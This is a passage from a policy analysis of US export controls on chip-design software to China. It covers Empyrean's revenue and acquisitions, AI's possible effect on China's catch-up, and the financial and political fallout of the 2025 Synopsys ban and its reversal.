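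Reinsch and Junusova wrote in 2025 that experts thought China unlikely to develop leading EDA tools for "at least another decade", or until about 2035. They do not name the experts. The passage also closely follows Kleinhans's paper and repeats his prediction that Chinese alternatives would appear for particular design steps but not for the whole process. Kleinhans had written "within this decade", so the later forecast may be his own with a date several years later, and it should not count as a second opinion. Reinsch and Junusova also quote Empyrean's view that asking it to replace Synopsys and Cadence fully was "like coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets". Empyrean had no commercial reason to play down its own products, though it may have had a political one.

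These forecasts concern the world's most advanced chips, but China needs less than that to blunt the controls. Its AI chip designers need tools that work for SMIC's best process, and they can combine Chinese tools with the American ones they already have. An incomplete set of Chinese tools could be enough for Huawei if it covers the design steps where the old American versions fail.

Randall argues that bans speed up the Chinese vendors' progress. EDA software improves through use, he writes, because even a carefully developed tool is full of bugs when customers first try it. Designers who can buy from Synopsys have little reason to put up with those bugs. If a ban forces them to use Chinese tools, they will find the bugs and the vendor can fix them. Yu Han, a marketing director at Empyrean, said in June 2025 that the company aimed to join the top tier of suppliers by exploiting its American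 rivals' difficulties in China.

The argument is plausible for tools that are nearly good enough. It is weaker where no Chinese tool exists, because customers have nothing to use and report faults in. Randall thought that losing all imported EDA tools would, for the time being, be a catastrophe for Chinese chipmaking. A ban could therefore delay China's AI chips in the short run and make later bans less effective.

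Empyrean's accounts so far show no surge in demand for its software. *华大九天的EDA拼图* (Yao, 2026), an analysis published by Sina Finance, reports that the company's revenue rose by 8.4 per cent in 2025 to CNY 1.325 billion, or about $185 million, but its sales of EDA software fell by 1.6 per cent. The growth came from technical services. In the first half of 2026, software sales rose by 4.9 per cent and services by 53.9 per cent. Each additional service contract needs more staff, while a vendor can sell a finished program again at little extra cost.

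Yao cautions that chip designers and factories take a long time to approve a new EDA product, and that some of the service work may be fitting tools to a customer's process. Software sales, though slow now, may therefore grow faster later. Zhang reports that Empyrean's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, but does not say how much of it came from software.

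### How much growth the controls caused

China was supporting its EDA companies long before the United States restricted Huawei. In the late 1990s, the government gave 100 million renminbi to seven chip-design companies under a programme called the 909 Project. Reinsch and Junusova include Empyrean among the seven, but it was founded only in 2009, so they presumably mean a predecessor. The Big Fund, the state's main investment vehicle for semiconductors, put money into Empyrean in 2018, a year before Huawei's listing.

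Chinese vendors' share of their home market nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020. Huawei's listing in the middle of that period may have contributed, but yearly figures cannot separate its effect from that of the subsidies. The first control on EDA software for China as a whole came in 2022, after growth in the Chinese share had slowed.

Chip-making equipment offers a comparison. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* found no simple relationship between export controls and the rate of Chinese progress. China had advanced most in sectors with no controls. This is evidence against treating every Chinese advance as a reaction to American policy, but it doesn't show that controls slow progress, because Washington tends to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy.

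The stronger argument that the controls helped Chinese vendors rests on private investment and customer demand. Kleinhans noted that many of the EDA start-ups in his survey were founded after 2018, when the technology dispute intensified. More than eight started in 2021 alone, and together they raised almost $400 million. He read the high valuations of newly listed Chinese vendors as a sign that chip designers were looking for domestic alternatives. The subsidies explain why China had companies ready to supply them. The controls probably gave those companies a larger market, but nobody has published an estimate that isolates this effect.

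State money still matters to Empyrean. In the first nine months of 2026 it reported a net profit of CNY 26.9 million, after counting CNY 53.0 million in government grants. Without the grants and other one-off items, it would have lost CNY 31.0 million. A private company might have cut its research budget, but Empyrean is state-controlled and can keep spending as long as the Chinese government regards EDA as a strategic need, regardless of US policy.

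### Buying the missing tools

In the autumn of 2026 Empyrean announced three investments to fill gaps in its digital tools. They target verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation (Li, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, November 2026).

Placement and routing is the most serious of these gaps, because without it a design remains a list of connections that no factory can print. Empyrean agreed to pay CNY 149 million for 6.90 per cent of Xinxingji, which sells what it calls China's first entirely self-developed digital placement-and-routing tool. *瞄准布局布线环节* (Chen, 2026) reports Empyrean's own assessment that Chinese vendors, which once had no such tools, now have some but still trail the international level. Well-known Chinese designers have tested Xinxingji's tool, and the company works closely with the main Chinese foundries.

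The next investment is in emulators for verifying designs. Empyrean plans to put CNY 150 million and its indirect stake in S2C into another Chinese company, Yake Hongyu, to encourage S2C and Yake Hongyu to merge, according to National Business Daily's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). Empyrean would then own 15.72 per cent of Yake Hongyu.

On 1 November Empyrean announced that it would take control of Easy-Logic, which makes tools for logic optimisation. The tools rework a network of gates so that it needs less power or space, or so that engineers can make late changes without starting again. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) links the purchase to Empyrean's plans for AI chips and three-dimensional circuits. Nearly a hundred digital chip designers have used Easy-Logic's products, but the company lost CNY 19.4 million in 2025. The parties had not yet signed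 the agreement when Empyrean announced it.

Synopsys and Cadence also grew by acquisition, but they mostly bought whole companies, which gave them control of the programmers and source code. Empyrean will have that control only over Easy-Logic, where its stake rises to about 74 per cent. It also owns a share of Xinxingji, a placement-and-routing company, and 7.13 per cent of another, Yifang Lianchuang. Yao points out that small stakes in two such companies do not give Empyrean a product it can sell as part of one design flow. The tools have to exchange data and support the same manufacturing processes, and their makers may prefer to keep their own plans and customers. Empyrean has also committed CNY 100 million to an EDA investment fund, but it appoints only one of the five people who decide what the fund buys.

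Empyrean announced in March 2025 that it would take over Xpeedic, whose products include EDA software for chip packages, but abandoned the deal that July, according to headlines in DoNews' *华大九天*. Buying foreign companies is difficult too. In August 2022, the British government blocked a bid linked to UniVista for the EDA company Pulsic, citing national security.

The new investments are evidence that Empyrean still lacked important parts of a digital flow in November 2026. They also make Kleinhans's forecast less secure than it was in 2022, because Chinese companies now sell versions of the missing tools. Empyrean might offer a connected flow for SMIC's processes before 2030, but it is much less likely to have one that matches Synopsys at 3 nm by then.

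### Whether AI shortens the catch-up

AI could change these forecasts, most of which were made before coding agents could take on large software projects. EDA tools consist largely of complicated algorithms that take a lot of code to implement. Agents can write and test such code quickly, which is especially helpful to China because it has only 4,500 EDA professionals. They could also write the software that passes data between tools from different companies, which is part of what Empyrean needs after its acquisitions.

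A vendor also needs the foundry's measurements of real silicon for its tools to predict signal delays correctly. An AI model cannot work out those measurements from published papers. SMIC has good reason to share its measurements with Chinese vendors, so this is no obstacle at 7 nm. But SMIC cannot supply data for a process it does not have, so Chinese vendors would still need data from TSMC or Samsung to prepare for the next generation.

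Users' trust takes longer to earn. Reinsch and Junusova cite a projected cost of $725 million to design a 2 nm chip. Designs for older processes cost less, but a layout error can still waste months of work and a production run. A designer will therefore want to know that other companies have used a tool successfully on similar chips. AI may help a vendor find bugs before customers do and fix them sooner, but it cannot supply a record of finished chips. Designers with no alternative, such as those at Huawei, may accept the risk earlier.

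The American vendors are using AI as well. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model meant to automate and speed up chip design. Investors had worried that AI would make EDA software unnecessary. Synopsys told them the same day that it expected revenue to rise 15 per cent to $11.15 billion in its 2027 financial year, partly because it was building AI into its tools. That is about sixty times Empyrean's 2025 revenue, although Synopsys also sells design IP and engineering simulation software.

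A model trained to use Synopsys's tools could widen Synopsys's lead over Empyrean, even while AI helps Empyrean write code. The model would have many more designs and users to learn from than a model for Empyrean's tools would, if Synopsys's customers allow it. Empyrean would then be trying to catch up with tools that improve faster than before.

Synopsys wants to sell something similar in China. Its chief product officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that it had begun exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build design tools for that market, according to ITHome's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). He said that a chip now had to be fully designed in less than a year. If the plan succeeds, Chinese companies could design chips faster, undermining the purpose of the controls, but they would also stay on American software, depriving Empyrean of the users it needs. Chinese customers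 would have to believe that Washington will let Synopsys keep serving them, which they have had reason to doubt since May 2025.

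## Synopsys: what the 2025 ban and its reversal cost

BIS notified Siemens of the ban before it notified Synopsys. The letter to Siemens was dated 23 May 2025, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), by the head of Siemens's industrial software business. On 28 May Synopsys (2025) repeated its forecast of $6.745 billion to $6.805 billion in revenue for the financial year to October, assuming that export controls did not change. The next day Synopsys received its own letter and suspended the forecast.

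Synopsys' *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter to July, lists the two export classifications in the letter, 3D991 and 3E991. These classifications cover ordinary design tools, which most Chinese companies could otherwise buy without a licence. The letter also applied to Chinese military end users outside China.

The ban cut existing customers off from service as well as new purchases. When it ended, Hemmelgarn said Siemens had restored full access to the software and resumed sales and support. Synopsys also had to restore access to its products. A Chinese company could therefore have lost the vendor's help, and perhaps the tools themselves, halfway through designing a chip.

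The letters came during a dispute over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. China had begun requiring licences for exports of several of them in April. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but Washington then accused Beijing of holding up shipments and restricted exports of EDA, jet-engine technology and ethane to China. Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed that China would ease its rare-earth exports while the United States lifted its recent restrictions. On 2 July BIS told Synopsys that the ban was over. It had lasted 34 days for Synopsys and about six weeks for Siemens.

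### The quarter of the ban

Synopsys's third financial quarter ran from May to July 2025, so the ban was in force for more than a third of it. On 9 September, Synopsys reported that total revenue for the quarter had risen by 14 per cent to $1.74 billion. Revenue from design automation, which includes EDA software and hardware, grew by 23 per cent to $1.31 billion, while revenue from design IP fell by 8 per cent to $427.6 million. The shares dropped by more than 18 per cent in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). They dropped by about a third over the next day.

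Some of the growth in design automation came from Ansys, an engineering-simulation company that Synopsys bought for $35 billion on 17 July. Ansys contributed about $78 million in two weeks. Without Ansys, design automation would have grown by about 16 per cent, mainly because customers wanted more of the hardware that tests chip designs.

On a call with analysts, Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, gave three reasons for the weakness in IP. The export restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China. A large foundry customer, which he did not name, had not produced the sales Synopsys expected after developing IP for it. Synopsys had also made poor decisions about which IP to develop. Ghazi called the ban and the foundry customer the primary causes but did not say how much each had cost. He also admitted that the company had set an aggressive target for IP and missed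 warning signs while trying to complete the Ansys purchase.

IP revenue fell by $35.5 million from $463.1 million a year earlier. Even if the ban had caused the whole fall, the loss would have been only 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. But that comparison may understate the damage, because Synopsys had expected to grow. On 28 May it forecast quarterly revenue of about $1.77 billion, excluding Ansys. Without Ansys it took in about $1.66 billion, some $108 million less. A Morgan Stanley analyst estimated on the call that IP revenue alone was about $120 million below expectations. All three of Ghazi's reasons contributed to that shortfall, so the ban must have caused only part of it.

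Sales in China are a more direct measure. Synopsys reported $247.3 million of revenue from China in the quarter, $19.4 million, or 7 per cent, less than a year earlier. In the six months before, when there was no general ban, that revenue had fallen by $131.4 million, or 28 per cent, from a year earlier. An extra week in the earlier year explains a little of that fall. Synopsys blamed the rest on China's economy and on trade restrictions, which at the time meant the older controls. IP sales in China could still have fallen by more than $19.4 million in the quarter of the ban if sales of other products there rose.

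Chinese revenue was also 57 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, according to OpenCapital's *China — Total Revenue*. Large orders for hardware and IP make quarterly revenue volatile, and customers may have hurried to buy in July after the ban ended. Synopsys published no monthly figures that could show whether they did.

Synopsys's accounting also delays when some of the harm appears in its revenue. The company records most IP revenue on delivery, so a cancelled deal lowers revenue at once. It spreads software licence revenue over the contract, usually about three years, so a Chinese customer that declined to renew in June 2025 would reduce software revenue only gradually. This may partly explain why the damage appeared in IP and not in EDA software.

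Cadence's experience suggests that the ban was not the main cause of Synopsys's bad quarter. Cadence received the same kind of letter, but Juby Babu of Reuters noted that in July it had raised its annual sales and profit forecasts. Cadence had neither Synopsys's problem with the foundry customer nor a $35 billion purchase to complete.

Synopsys's forecast for annual earnings per share is also a poor guide to the cost of the ban. Synopsys cut it from about $15.15 to about $12.78, which SiliconANGLE attributed to the weak IP business. But the new forecast also included the cost of buying Ansys. Synopsys had expected to receive $118 million in net interest and similar items, but now expected to pay about $93 million. It also had about 5 per cent more shares to divide its profit among.

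### China's share of the business

Synopsys reported record revenue of $7.05 billion for fiscal 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before. The note *Revenue* in its annual accounts attributes 10.7 per cent of that total to Ansys. Without Ansys, revenue would have been about $6.30 billion, an increase of only 3 per cent.

That is about $475 million below the midpoint of the forecast Synopsys made just before receiving its letter. The ban cannot explain most of the shortfall. For it to do so, Synopsys would have to have been expecting almost $1.3 billion from China, 30 per cent more than in its best year there, even though its Chinese sales had been falling for six months.

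Synopsys' *Segment Disclosure* gives the yearly figures for 2023 to 2025, and Bullfincher's *Synopsys's Revenue by Region* gives the figure for 2022. The 2021 figure is an estimate based on OpenCapital's growth rate. The 2021 and 2022 figures may not be fully comparable with the rest, because Synopsys later sold its software-testing business and removed it from its accounts.

| Financial year to October | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
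|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $560 million | – |
| 2022 | $795 million | – |
| 2023 | $855 million | 16.1% |
| 2024 | $990 million | 16.1% |
| 2025 | $814 million | 11.5% |

Synopsys's revenue from China kept growing for two years after the GAAFET control of 2022, which fits the earlier finding that Chinese designers could still buy most American tools. It then fell by $175 million in 2025. Three-quarters of that fall came in the first half of the financial year, before the ban. Soon after the ban began, analysts surveyed in Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* expected $830 million for the year, and the result was only slightly lower. China's share of revenue fell partly because Synopsys added Ansys to the total. Without Ansys, the share would have been at most 13 per cent.

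Synopsys's revenue from design IP returned to growth a year after the ban. In the quarter to July 2026 it was $473.8 million, 11 per cent more than in the quarter of the ban and slightly more than in the same quarter of 2024. Over the first nine months of fiscal 2026, it was still just below its level a year earlier. Synopsys does not publish IP revenue by country, so the recovery could have come from the data-centre boom outside China. The company is due to report full-year results for fiscal 2026 on 8 December, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Synopsys za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026*.

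### Lost sales and American research

Critics say broad controls weaken the companies whose technology makes the controls possible. Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's technology industry, made this argument in *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (2020), a paper on American policy towards Huawei and sales of EDA and chip-making equipment to China. EDA vendors that lose Chinese customers have less to spend on the next generation of tools, while the Chinese rivals that win those customers have more. Over time the United States could lose the lead it was trying to exploit.

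Synopsys spent 36 per cent of its revenue on research and development in the first nine months of fiscal 2025. If it kept to that share but permanently lost all its Chinese sales, its research budget would fall by roughly 11.5 per cent, or about $290 million a year. That would hurt, but Synopsys would still spend more than ten times as much on research as Empyrean does. It could also protect the budget by accepting lower profits, as its adjusted operating profit was $2.6 billion in fiscal 2025.

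Synopsys protected its research spending when its Chinese sales fell in 2025. Over those nine months, its revenue from China was 21 per cent lower than a year earlier, but growth elsewhere paid for a 13 per cent rise in research spending. In September Synopsys announced that it would cut about 10 per cent of its staff. It attributed the cuts to a product review and savings from AI, and they followed a very large merger, so they are not evidence that the ban reduced research.

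The usual reply to Fuller's argument is that EDA companies need China less than makers of factory equipment do. Kleinhans's figures supported that reply in 2022, and China's share of Synopsys's revenue has since fallen. An equipment maker that earned a third of its revenue in China would find it much harder to keep its research budget intact after a ban, so Fuller's argument seems weaker for EDA than for equipment.

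The case against a permanent ban rests more on what Chinese companies would gain than on what American ones would lose. Synopsys earned $814 million in China in 2025, more than four times the entire revenue of its Chinese rival Empyrean. If a permanent ban sent even a quarter of that money to Empyrean, its revenue would more than double, though it would need products good enough for the new customers to buy. Synopsys could replace the same amount with a good year in South Korea and the United States.

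A short ban has little effect in either direction. The vendor loses some sales, and Chinese customers hardly have time to test another supplier's tools before they can buy American ones again, but the ban does give them a reason to start testing.

### A security control as a bargaining chip

The reversal raised doubts about whether the ban was for national security, which was Washington's justification for its earlier EDA controls. Critics can ask why ordinary design tools were too dangerous to sell to China in June but safe in July, although nothing had changed except China's policy on rare earths. Trivium China, a research firm, read the ban as a negotiating tactic.

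The timing supports that reading. The ban began when the rare-earth dispute was at its worst and ended as part of the settlement. BIS also imposed the ban through letters to specific companies, which it could send and withdraw without publishing a rule. A ban of a few weeks could do little to limit China's supply of AI chips, because a complex chip takes a year or more to design.

Defenders of the ban can answer that it worked as a tactic. American manufacturers needed the magnets, and China agreed to ease their export within weeks of the first letter. On this view, China made concessions because it could not do without the software. Randall's warning of a catastrophe for Chinese chipmaking suggests the threat was serious.

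It is difficult to say how much of China's concession was in return for lifting the EDA ban, since the United States also lifted its restrictions on jet-engine technology and ethane. The benefit did not last long, because on 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths. President Trump responded the next day by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November.

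Those software controls never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce that suspended the Affiliates Rule and China's new rare-earth controls. When Covington's lawyers listed the current controls in June 2026, they did not include a general one on critical software. So within six months Washington had imposed one broad software ban, threatened another, and given up both in exchange for rare earths.

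This is a reasonable way to use leverage, but it conflicts with the original purpose of the controls, which was to hold back China's AI chips. That requires keeping a ban in place for years, whatever China offers, rather than lifting it in return for a concession. After July 2025, Chinese officials had good reason to think that a broad EDA ban was negotiable and that they could end the next one by restricting rare earths again. The narrower controls on GAAFET tools and listed companies survived both truces, so the episode is weaker evidence of how committed Washington is to those.

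### The Ansys approval

China could also put pressure on Synopsys directly, through its review of the company's purchase of Ansys. By 28 May 2025 every regulator except China's had cleared the purchase, according to MarketBeat's *Synopsys Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The Financial Times reported in June that the Chinese regulator had postponed its decision after the American ban. Ghazi later said he had travelled to China six times during the quarter to work on the deal. China approved the purchase with conditions after the ban ended, and Synopsys completed it 15 days after BIS withdrew the letter.

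The sequence of events and the Financial Times report make it likely that the approval was connected to the exchange, though neither government has said so. The regulator also had competition questions to consider, and British and European authorities had examined the deal closely. Synopsys risked much more than a few weeks of lost sales, because it had already borrowed about $10 billion to pay for Ansys. China can use the same method against any American vendor that needs its approval for a merger, which is a serious threat in an industry that has grown through acquisitions.

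### What Chinese customers concluded

Ghazi said that the ban affected customers for much longer than it was in force. He said Chinese companies were asking whether to sign multi-year contracts with Synopsys and how much of their work to base on its products. They also worried that they might start a chip and be unable to "tape it out" (send the finished design to a factory). He expected the problem to continue beyond that quarter and warned of a "muted" year for IP.

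He had a reason to stress the ban, since investors would blame him less for it than for his own decisions about IP. But the worry he described is sensible. Changing tools is slow, so even a small chance of another ban could persuade a customer to keep a Chinese alternative ready.

Revenue does not yet show a large loss of trust. Synopsys's sales in China were 21 per cent higher in the quarter to January 2026 than a year earlier, according to OpenCapital, but the later figure includes Ansys. Much of the revenue also came from contracts signed before the ban, because software revenue arrives over about three years. Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* reports that Synopsys's managers spoke of continuing weakness in China and of business moving to local suppliers. Little of that business seems to have reached Empyrean in 2025, when its software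 sales fell slightly. Smaller Chinese vendors may have won it, or customers may have begun trials that had not yet led to purchases.

Chinese companies could therefore conclude from those five or six weeks that their American tools can stop working without notice, which is a reason to pay for substitutes even while sales continue. The Chinese government could conclude that it can bargain to restore access. Both lessons weaken a future ban, and Synopsys cannot undo them. In September 2025, Synopsys told investors that it expected further changes to the export rules but could not forecast their scope or timing. Its Chinese customers have to plan their next chips with no better information.
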